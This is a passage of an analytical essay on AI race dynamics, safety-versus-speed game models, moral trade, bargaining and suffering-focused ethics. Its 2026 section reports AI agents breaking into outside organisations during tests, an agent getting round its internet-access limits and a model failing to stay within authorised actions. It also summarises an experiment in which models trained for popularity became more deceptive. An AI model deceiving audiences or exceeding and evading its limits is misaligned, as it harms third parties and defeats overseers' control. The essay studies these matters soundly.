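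Even if the risk is much lower than 45%, as most developers probably believe, they may not be in an arms race. Grace shows this with a more elaborate model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In her example, misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The opponent puts everything into speed. A player who puts everything into safety can't finish first, but half of that safety work also benefits the opponent. Putting everything into safety is still the player's best choice, because getting the opponent halfway to full safety is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system.

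This is a good counterexample to the idea that a rational player must speed up when the other side does. But the player hardly minds losing, because an opponent with aligned AI produces an excellent future 95% of the time. In the 2013 model's terms, enmity is very low. A company that wants the profits for itself, or a government that fears its rival's rule more than an accident, would decide differently. The example also depends on the opponent using the safety research, which one in a hurry might not do.

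In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes what developers are doing from what it is in their interest to do. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but it doesn't follow that any of them should be. Developers use the race to justify imposing risks on other people, and others use it to argue that coordination is hopeless, but both arguments require racing to be a good strategy. Grace also wrote in *Time* that the AI itself may win this race.

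Grace's argument is persuasive about what developers should do but less reassuring about what they will do, because developers disagree about the risk. Suppose one company puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and its rival puts it at 60%. In the simple game above, the first company builds whatever its rival does. The second would have held back if the first had, but once the first builds, the second does better by building too. The more optimistic company's choice therefore leads both to build, and that company is also more likely to be underestimating the danger.

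### How much risk would selfish companies accept?

Even companies that agreed about the risk and slowed down when it was in their interest might accept far more danger than other people would. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can each advance at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

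When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, each has a selfish reason to slow down, even if no government forces it to. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, as in Grace's game.

Their formulas give a test for when the danger is constant. Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% a year if they keep to the pace of safety research. Restraint lowers their growth by 5 percentage points, so they prefer it only if racing carries at least a 5% annual risk of disaster. At 4% they would both rather race, although that risk adds up to about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years.

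The companies accept this because they can lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that they would slow down at a lower level of danger if they also counted everyone else's losses. A person whose children might die in the disaster would hardly accept a one-in-three chance of it for an extra 5% of growth in somebody else's company.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a company that can hide its progress for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh similarly found that companies push the technology further into danger when they learn about their rivals' progress more slowly. These results are further reasons to doubt that a race is safer when companies know less about each other.

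In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two reasons why companies go too fast. One is that a catastrophe at any company destroys them all, so each company bears only part of the danger it creates. The other is the prize for arriving first. Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through that period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose their speed jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

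If shared danger and impatience were the companies' only reasons for going fast, they would accept an extra month of delay for about a tenth of the reduction in total danger that it would bring when they race. Gan concludes that the prize must explain the rest. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the joint pace, averaged over two methods of calculation. That share is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

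These figures are only as reliable as the model's inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusts the model so that companies choose to race at that speed, so the model can't be evidence that they will. Its result about safety research is more useful. Making every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. If Gan is right, a company can devote a large share of its computing power to safety and still be careless, because it leaves too little time for the research to produce results.

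### How people behave in a race

An experiment with human players suggests that fear of losing matters more than a careful calculation of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

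People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, as the researchers had predicted they would. A separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict how they would play either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

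The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm the patterns. The players also risked only their own winnings. In an AI race, much of the danger falls on other people, which might make developers either more careful or less. But the findings fit Grace's suggestion that people can race because others are racing, without working out whether racing is in their own interest.

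### Training AI to win customers and votes

Competition can also affect what developers train their systems to do. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, all under instructions to stay truthful.

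For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a text about it. Another language model played twenty readers with different personalities, who commented on both versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the more popular version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They compared the trained models with the originals on products, candidates and articles that weren't used in training.

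The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in percentage points | Behaviour | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
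| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the pitch described a "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another example, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78.

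El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. In the exception, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by more than a quarter even as the posts became more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require more deception.

Many of the increases are small. Llama misrepresented about three more products in every thousand after training, which could easily be noise. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by about 31 posts in every thousand, which is much harder to dismiss. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. It is also debatable whether populist rhetoric should count as misalignment, since a candidate may sincerely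 want it.

Some of the results depended on how El and Zou described the simulated readers. When the descriptions included only demographic details such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but disinformation in the election statements didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

At least one of the gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't buy anything, so they couldn't discover a false claim, such as that the watch case was silicone, and return the product. The experiment rewards popularity and has no penalty for lying, so it leaves out much of what keeps real sellers honest. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented facts because they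 can draw on outside knowledge.

Companies can also refuse to allow some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system blocked the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that developers can unintentionally make a system less honest if they train it to please an audience and don't check how it does so. It doesn't show whether companies under competitive pressure skip those checks.

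### What did the companies do in 2026?

Anthropic's change of policy looks like evidence that competition makes AI developers less careful, or at least that they expect it to. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

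This is close to what the 2013 model predicts, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between competitors (d/e). With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.05 allows only 0.1. A company with no lead can't take any precautions that slow it down without falling behind.

One reasonable defence of the change is that if one careful company stops, its rivals may carry on without it. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly when one company restrains itself, so the danger falls much less than it would if every company restrained itself. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than keeping one that the company expects to break. But a believable promise to hold back can lead a rival to hold back too, as in Grace's game, so Anthropic gave up some of that influence when it withdrew the promise.

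Several events later in the year are evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

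Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal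 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

Developers made these decisions even though two weeks of idle training is expensive and rivals could use a missed release to win customers, so competitive pressure doesn't always override caution. Grace (2022) gives older examples of people holding back from valuable technologies, such as human cloning, and concludes that economic forces are weaker than many people think.

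The pauses are weaker evidence about dangers nobody has seen yet. Companies paused after break-ins or failed controls, and the shelved release followed a test that caught the problem. In the race models, the disaster is final, so a company that waits for a serious failure before slowing down would wait too long. Small failures may come first, as they did in 2026, and companies that respond to each one might avoid the large one. But this works only if dangerous systems fail visibly while they are still weak enough to stop. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, and a company loses little of its lead by pausing for a few weeks.

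The chief executives may want more restraint than they can exercise alone without falling behind. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh report, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him. People caught in a race they don't want would say this, though an executive risks little by calling for a slowdown that also binds rivals.

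### Which dangers do companies have their own reasons to prevent?

Ordinary commercial motives could explain most of the caution in 2026. A business won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores the limits of its authority, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have been hard to sell. An organisation that suffers a break-in knows it has been harmed and can sue. News of such incidents also damages an AI developer's reputation with customers and governments.

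For dangers like these, competition might even help, because a company with no rivals could sell an unreliable system to customers who had no alternative. And not every market forces companies to match a rival's carelessness. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the safety investments of companies that use a language model. In this analysis, each company's investment is roughly independent of the others' as long as access to the language model doesn't let one company drive the others out of the market and the penalty for lacking extra safety data is small. A race for an overwhelming advantage is different, because the winner might drive everyone else out.

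Companies have weaker commercial motives to prevent harm when the victims aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they also have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, the user may be a satisfied customer even though the victim is harmed.

A company also can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company, which would go bankrupt after paying the first trillion, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. Holding the company liable for the full damage wouldn't change this, although a law requiring it to buy enough insurance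 might. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

Customers can't punish deception they don't notice. The buyer of a watch case will eventually find out what it is made of, but someone who reads a false death toll may never check it. If people prefer the more deceptive post, customer choice rewards the deception. Customers would also fail to punish an AI system that behaved well whenever its users were watching and pursued other goals when they weren't.

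We also can't rely on customers to protect those who buy nothing. A meat producer might welcome a well-tested, perfectly obedient AI system that fits twice as many chickens into a shed. Customers might see no difference in a product made by digital minds that suffer. Future generations can't stop buying from a company that harms them. For value systems that give these groups great weight, competition can leave much of the danger in place even when it makes companies careful about everything their customers care about.

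## How can cooperation leave every value system better off?

Rival companies could all gain by agreeing to take more care, since none of them wants an AI that fails. It is harder to see how groups with opposing values could all gain by sharing influence over what the AI does. If some people want to preserve wild nature and others want to end the suffering in it, whatever one group gains, the other seems to lose.

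Suppose two equally strong camps are competing for all the resources a future civilisation could use, and call that total 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting everything.

The simplest reason to share is that fighting wastes resources. If two camps are equally likely to win a war that destroys 20% of the total, each can expect an average of 40% of the original total from fighting, compared with 50% from an even split. In an AI race, much of the waste is the risk of disaster. If racing has a 30% chance of producing a misaligned system that takes everything, each camp's expected share is 35% (0.7 × 0.5).

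Sharing also removes the risk of ending up with nothing, which matters to a camp that values its first resources more than later ones. If the value of a camp's resources is their square root, half of everything is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while a 50% chance of winning everything in a fight is worth 0.5, even if the fight destroys nothing. Tomasik gives the extreme case of someone who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for a second galaxy. If she had a 1% chance of winning a fight, a deal could raise her chance of getting what she wants to nearly 100%, while taking almost nothing from anyone else. Both sides can gain even if only one dislikes risk, just as an insurance company profits from selling fire insurance to a homeowner who fears a fire.

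The camps may also want different things. Tomasik imagines one camp that needs stars to power happy simulated minds and another that needs planets with iron and carbon to make steel paperclips. Suppose the first camp gets 90% of its value from stars and 10% from planets, and the second gets the reverse. Splitting both resources equally gives each camp 50% of its possible value, but giving the first camp all the stars and the second all the planets gives each 90%.

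| The two camps' situation | Value of fighting, to each | Value of the best deal, to each |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting destroys 20% of resources | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Value is the square root of resources | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| They care mostly about different resources | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value rises in proportion to the same resources | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last three rows, fighting destroys nothing. Camps like those in the last row value a guaranteed half of everything exactly as much as a 50% chance of getting everything, so they have a reason to share only if fighting destroys something.

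Such camps might still gain if one thing could serve both. Tomasik imagines a staple with room for paperclips inside it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this a *hybrid good*, and give the example of a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But they doubt that hybrids would help two camps that each want as much as possible of something very specific, because the best way to make one thing is rarely a good way to make the other. Similar beliefs can also leave less room for a bargain. For example, two people who value worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

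### Trades between moral views

People already make small bargains of this kind. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who gives about $100 a year to the poor. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that she will give 1% of her income and he will stop eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but his small sacrifice sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

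In Ord's second example, two people want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights campaign, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control campaign. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both support.

The deal can work even if both are biased. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then believes the two donations together would help their cause as much as a single $500 donation to their own side. They should still agree to the swap if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

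Sometimes every available project leaves one person worse off than no deal would. Suppose two people each get 5 from working alone. If they join forces on one person's project, that person gets 9 and the other gets 4, so whoever would get 4 refuses. Ord suggests that they choose the project by tossing a coin, which gives each of them an expected 6.5, or that the person who gets 9 pay the other.

Large groups can gain by paying for something together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives less poverty in distant countries and an end to factory farming as examples. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on themselves at 1 and a dollar spent on ending factory farming at 0.01. Nobody has a reason to give alone. But if they all agree to give a dollar, each gives up 1 in value and gets 1,000 × 0.01, or 10.

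Moral trade is less common than its appeal would suggest. Before the 2012 US election, the website Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved legal questions about political donations. Some people also refuse such trades on principle. Tomasik cites research in which offering people money for something they held sacred made them less willing to compromise, although they were more willing to exchange one sacred value for another.

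Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Receipts and inspections help only with the first worry. AI agreements could have the same problem, because a company might ask for concessions in return for delaying a system it couldn't have finished on time.

### Why do people fight when they could share?

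Wars are an obvious objection to this, because they happen even though they harm both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why the two sides don't agree beforehand on the result they expect and avoid the damage of fighting.

Suppose two states, A and B, are bargaining over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

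More generally, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share is between

p − a and p + b

Because war always costs something, there is always a gap between these two numbers, even if one side is much stronger. If A has an 80% chance of winning and the costs are still $20 each, A will accept anything above $60, and B will accept any deal that leaves A with less than $100.

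The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the two can divide whatever they are fighting over. Some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided, but Fearon thinks states can usually get round this by paying money, making concessions on something else or drawing lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) replies that indivisible prizes aren't a separate cause of war, and that the real problem in such cases is making a promise the other side can rely on.

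Fearon's own explanation has two main parts. One is that each side knows things about its strength and determination that the other doesn't. If both states feel sure of winning, each expects war to be worth $100 − $20, or $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Neither can simply believe what the other says about its strength, because each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal.

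The other part is the *commitment problem*. In Assadi's example of the 60–40 division, both sides may prefer a deal to war, but one will later have a reason to break it.

### Would advanced AI make these obstacles smaller?

In the short run, it could make both of them worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to a race for superintelligence. Satellites can photograph tanks and reveal roughly how much computing power a data centre has, but they can't show which algorithms are running there. Rivals will know even less if developers keep their best systems for internal use. Spies or inspectors could reduce this uncertainty, but a state that learned how far behind it was might become more willing to attack.

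The commitment problem is more serious. According to the post, a country that develops superintelligence alone would have an over 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave the rest of the world unable to restrain it. Countries normally punish a broken treaty by cutting trade or ending military cooperation, but such a country would have little to fear from these penalties.

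Suppose that A, in the $100 example, is about to gain this advantage and promises B half of the money afterwards. War now is worth an expected $30 to B, while the promise is worth $50 times the probability that A keeps it. B therefore does better by attacking unless it is at least 60% confident that A will keep the promise. Both sides lose from this mistrust, because each would rather have $50 than fight for an expected $30.

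A could try to pay in advance, but most of the wealth wouldn't exist until A had built the AI, and A could then take back whatever it had paid.

In the longer run, AI might make commitments much easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible and that AI delegates could search for good deals with very little effort. The post on war suggests that AI might improve lie detection enough to show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. It also proposes building an AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others.

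Countries need reliable promises before one of them gains a decisive advantage, but the best tools for making such promises may arrive only afterwards. An AI that refuses to help with conquest would be useful earlier, but only if rivals could check that it would refuse and that its owner couldn't retrain it. Checking this requires the testing that careful development is supposed to provide. So cooperation depends on care more than their separate definitions suggest, since nobody should rely on a misaligned AI to enforce a contract.

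### Could people come to agree instead?

People with different values wouldn't need to bargain if better information and more time to think led them all to the same values. Many readers of early drafts of the Forethought essay thought even a dictator would probably work out what makes a future good and then pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely.

People with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once people have plenty of them. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds that feel only uniform bliss. The second might see little value in such minds, since they might have hardly any wants to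 satisfy.

People today have also done little moral reflection, and their views could move further apart as they do more. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

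Advice from superintelligent AI might correct factual errors without changing what people want. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. People could choose AI advisers the same way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then consider moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If such truths exist, they might seem so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If they don't exist, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters could disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of minds should have them.

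These are good reasons to doubt that everyone will agree, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether the future will be nearly as good as it could be, and they assume that only a narrow range of futures would qualify. Careful cooperation only has to produce a better future than unchecked competition would. Two groups with incompatible ideals can both prefer a decent compromise to a 50% chance of getting nothing.

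MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about partial agreement combined with trade. For example, if most people cared only a little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who cared a great deal could pay them to treat those minds better. This works only if the minority has something to offer and the rules let it trade. A majority could ban something it merely found distasteful, even if a minority thought it was the most valuable thing in the universe. If only a few people held power, the minority's view might not be represented at all.

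### How threats can destroy the gains

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he agrees, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

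A few threats could outweigh the gains from a great deal of trade. Suppose 99% of all resources go to things that a value system considers good, and 1% go to carrying out threats against it. If a unit of resources can create 99 times as much harm as good, the gains and losses cancel out. A suffering-focused view is especially vulnerable because it gives so much weight to the harm. People with strong principles may also refuse to make threats, and so lose resources to others who do.

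Ord describes a milder version of this problem. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks such behaviour is unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they saw that the offers were making things worse. This is less reassuring for Bob, because he didn't make an offer and can't stop Alice from making a threat.

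Rivals can also threaten each other under unchecked competition, with no court or treaty to stop them. Threats therefore count against cooperation only if cooperation makes them more common or more effective. It might, by making it easier to contact a victim, prove that a threat is serious and collect the payment. The binding contracts that could make promises believable could do the same for threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing threats would be worth a large sacrifice, but they aren't sure that every camp would accept a legal system that prevented them.

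### Would abundance make sharing cheaper than fighting?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could weaken the motive for conflict by making far more resources available. If the total stays the same, one side can gain only what the other loses. If it grows a thousandfold, half of the new total is 500 times the old one, and getting 90% instead seems much less important than making sure the growth happens.

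Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Suppose two sides each have half of today's resources, and growth would increase the total. They can split the larger total equally, or one side can try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the conflict prevents the growth and both sides keep what they have now. The table gives the chance of success the attempt would need to be worthwhile.

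| How the side values resources | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same value | 41% | 92% |
| Value rises in proportion to resources | 29% | 56% |

On the logarithmic scale, sharing a thousandfold increase is worth ln(1,000), or 6.9, and taking 90% of it is worth ln(1,800), or 7.5. Risking the 6.9 to gain another 0.6 makes sense only for a side that is almost certain to succeed.

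The result depends on whether a conflict would prevent the growth. If it wouldn't, and the loser still got 10% of the total, the required chance of winning on the logarithmic scale would be 73%, however much the total grew. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when a conflict could lead to a devastating war or a hasty release of misaligned AI, and weaker when the winner could take over smoothly.

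Abundance also does less to restrain a camp that values each additional resource as much as the last. Such camps might become more common as people get richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who have satisfied their ordinary wants may turn to limitless ones, such as owning more galaxies or building ever more shrines to themselves. If so, an agreement would be easier to reach before the wealth arrives, while most people would still be delighted with a small part of it. Tomasik also prefers an early deal, because camps could divide up the universe more easily before the first spacecraft leave than after their colonies are millions of light years apart.

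Some people mainly want to be richer than their neighbours, and growth can't give that to everyone. *An Adverse Social Welfare Effect of Quadruply Gainful Trade* (Stark and Kosiorowski, 2020) describes how trade between two economies can raise everyone's income but still lower total welfare, because people dislike having less than those they now compare themselves with. Drexler accepts that concern for status limits his argument and that the desire for power over others is a bigger problem. He also thinks a weaker state could still be secure if technology favoured defence, though he leaves most of that argument for elsewhere.

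### Policies that many camps could support

Negotiators may be able to agree on some things before they settle every camp's share. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the weight each camp gives a policy, whatever that weight is now.

One government might want developers to spend 5% of their budgets on safety and another might want 20%. If superintelligence makes a disaster more likely and much worse, both have a reason to ask for more than they do now. They can both support higher spending without agreeing on how much or why. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that most views have more reason than usual to prevent races that leave too little time for safety. They also note that countries competing for business might drop their protections for digital workers.

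Advice that would defeat itself if everyone followed it does not count. For example, superintelligence might give state A more reason to attack B, and B more reason to attack A. The advice "attack each other more" would then suit each state individually, but neither would want both to follow it.

This approach seems more practical than looking for a complete settlement, but it works only while the camps want to move in the same direction. People who hope that superintelligence will extend their own lives want it soon, while others may be happy to wait a century. Both groups could support more safety research if it caused no delay, but they could disagree about research that delayed superintelligence.

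The same problem arises with power. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest it might be worth favouring a path that gives one actor enough of an advantage to stabilise the world if coordination fails, but Forethought, in its work on moral public goods, tentatively favours spreading power widely because that creates more opportunities for trade. A camp that expected the dominant actor to be hostile would have an even stronger reason to object to giving one actor that advantage.

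### Why the gains need not be fair

Even a deal that benefits everyone can be very unequal, because each side will accept anything better than what it expects to get by fighting. A side that would probably lose will accept very little.

Tomasik illustrates this with the deep ecologists and animal welfarists from the earlier example, again scoring victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If w is the welfarists' score under a deal, he assumes that the ecologists can get at most

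100 − w²/100

To choose a deal, he uses a solution by the mathematician John Nash. Each side's gain is measured against what it would get by fighting, and the chosen deal is the one where the two gains multiplied together are largest.

If both camps have a 50% chance of winning, this gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The welfarists still gain 14 compared with fighting, which is more than the ecologists' gain of 8. But the welfarists' score is just over half what they got when the camps were equally strong, even though their arguments are no worse and the animals suffer just as much.

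Because the terms of a deal depend on what would happen without one, each side has a reason to strengthen its position before negotiating. A country might build up its AI programme mainly to get better terms. If its rivals did the same, together they could waste much of what the agreement was supposed to save. A group that expects to grow has a reason to wait instead. Tomasik, for example, thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering shouldn't settle for too little while it is still small.

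The rules of negotiation can also affect the outcome. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proves that two parties who play well will reach an efficient compromise if they take turns offering a set of options from which the other must choose. This is similar to letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. But both parties have to agree to the procedure first, and a country that could take most of what it wants by force might not.

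A larger total doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments* (Glick and Lozada, 2025) criticises economists for treating a gain in total wealth as a gain for society, when free trade has left some workers with large and lasting losses. The winners could have compensated them, but often didn't. Similarly, suppose an AI agreement raises the total from 100 to 150 but cuts one small camp's share from 10 to 5. The others could easily cover that loss, but the agreement is a Pareto improvement only if they do.

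Refusing to sign an agreement gives a small group leverage only if the others need its consent. Animals and future generations can't refuse, so they get only what some party to the agreement wants to give them.

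## Does careful development also serve those who most want to prevent suffering?

Of all the views with many adherents, suffering-focused views may be the hardest test for the claim that careful development is better for every value system. Careful development makes civilisation more likely to survive and spread through space, and a larger civilisation can contain more suffering even if most of its members are happy. Some people with these views also try to speak for animals and digital minds, which can't refuse an agreement.

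Suppose careless development leaves 10 billion people on Earth, half of them miserable, and careful development leads to 10 trillion people on many planets, 1% of them miserable. Most people would choose the second future. But it contains 100 billion miserable people and the first contains only 5 billion, so someone who cared only about preventing suffering would choose the first.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, technology on Earth has already enabled massive increases in suffering, while plausibly improving the average human life. Factory farming is the obvious example.

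Few people care only about suffering. Gloor uses the broader term *downside-focused* for views that in practice mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. Someone with such a view may be glad when happy people come into existence, but find it much less urgent than preventing misery. As a rough guide, he suggests that a view qualifies if it treats reducing extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. In the example above, someone who gives a miserable life 100 times the weight of a happy one would still narrowly choose the larger future, though the choice changes at a weight of about 104.

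### Would carelessness leave space empty?

The example assumes that careless development prevents anyone from colonising space. A nuclear war that killed everyone might do that, but a misaligned AI that killed everyone could still colonise space, because more resources help with almost any goal. Preventing such a takeover therefore changes who colonises space, though colonisation may happen either way. This is why Gloor treats AI differently from other threats to human survival.

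His essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists several ways an uncontrolled AI could cause suffering. The AI would need capable workers, and the ability to learn may be linked to the ability to feel, so those workers might suffer. It might simulate evolution on many planets to find out how common intelligent aliens are, repeating millions of years of animals' pain each time. It might also fight another civilisation.

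An AI that didn't care about suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest benefit to its goal. One that cared even moderately could run fewer or less detailed simulations and design workers that were happy most of the time. Tomasik's earlier point about hurried developers, from his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, concerns the same dangers. These include "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger program that might have feelings of their own.

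These dangers depend largely on whether a computer can host a mind that suffers. Gloor describes an exact software copy of someone's brain in a robot body with a lifelike face. It would behave just as the person would and plead that it was conscious, and he asks how anyone could be certain that it wasn't. This is a good reason not to rule out digital suffering, but it is weaker evidence that a program running a mine could suffer, because that program has much less in common with a person. Gloor thinks even a 5% chance that digital minds can suffer would matter a great deal, because there could be so many of them.

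### When more resources for everyone make things worse

Tomasik accepts that his argument for a slower, wiser world has exceptions, including disaster shelters, which would help a few survivors rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. Many altruists support shelters because they want humanity to colonise space. Tomasik probably opposes them, because they make colonisation more likely without making the colonists more humane. Suppose 10 people support shelters and 1 opposes them, and progress depends on the difference, which is 9. If better education multiplies both groups by 100, the difference grows to 900, so shelters have 100 times as much net support even though the opponents' share hasn't changed.

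The example works because absolute numbers matter. In an election, where only shares count, multiplying both sides by 100 would change nothing. The two groups could also make a deal in which the supporters got their shelters and paid for research on preventing suffering. Tomasik hopes there aren't many other exceptions, but careful AI development could be one if it mainly gave more resources to people who wanted to fill space with life.

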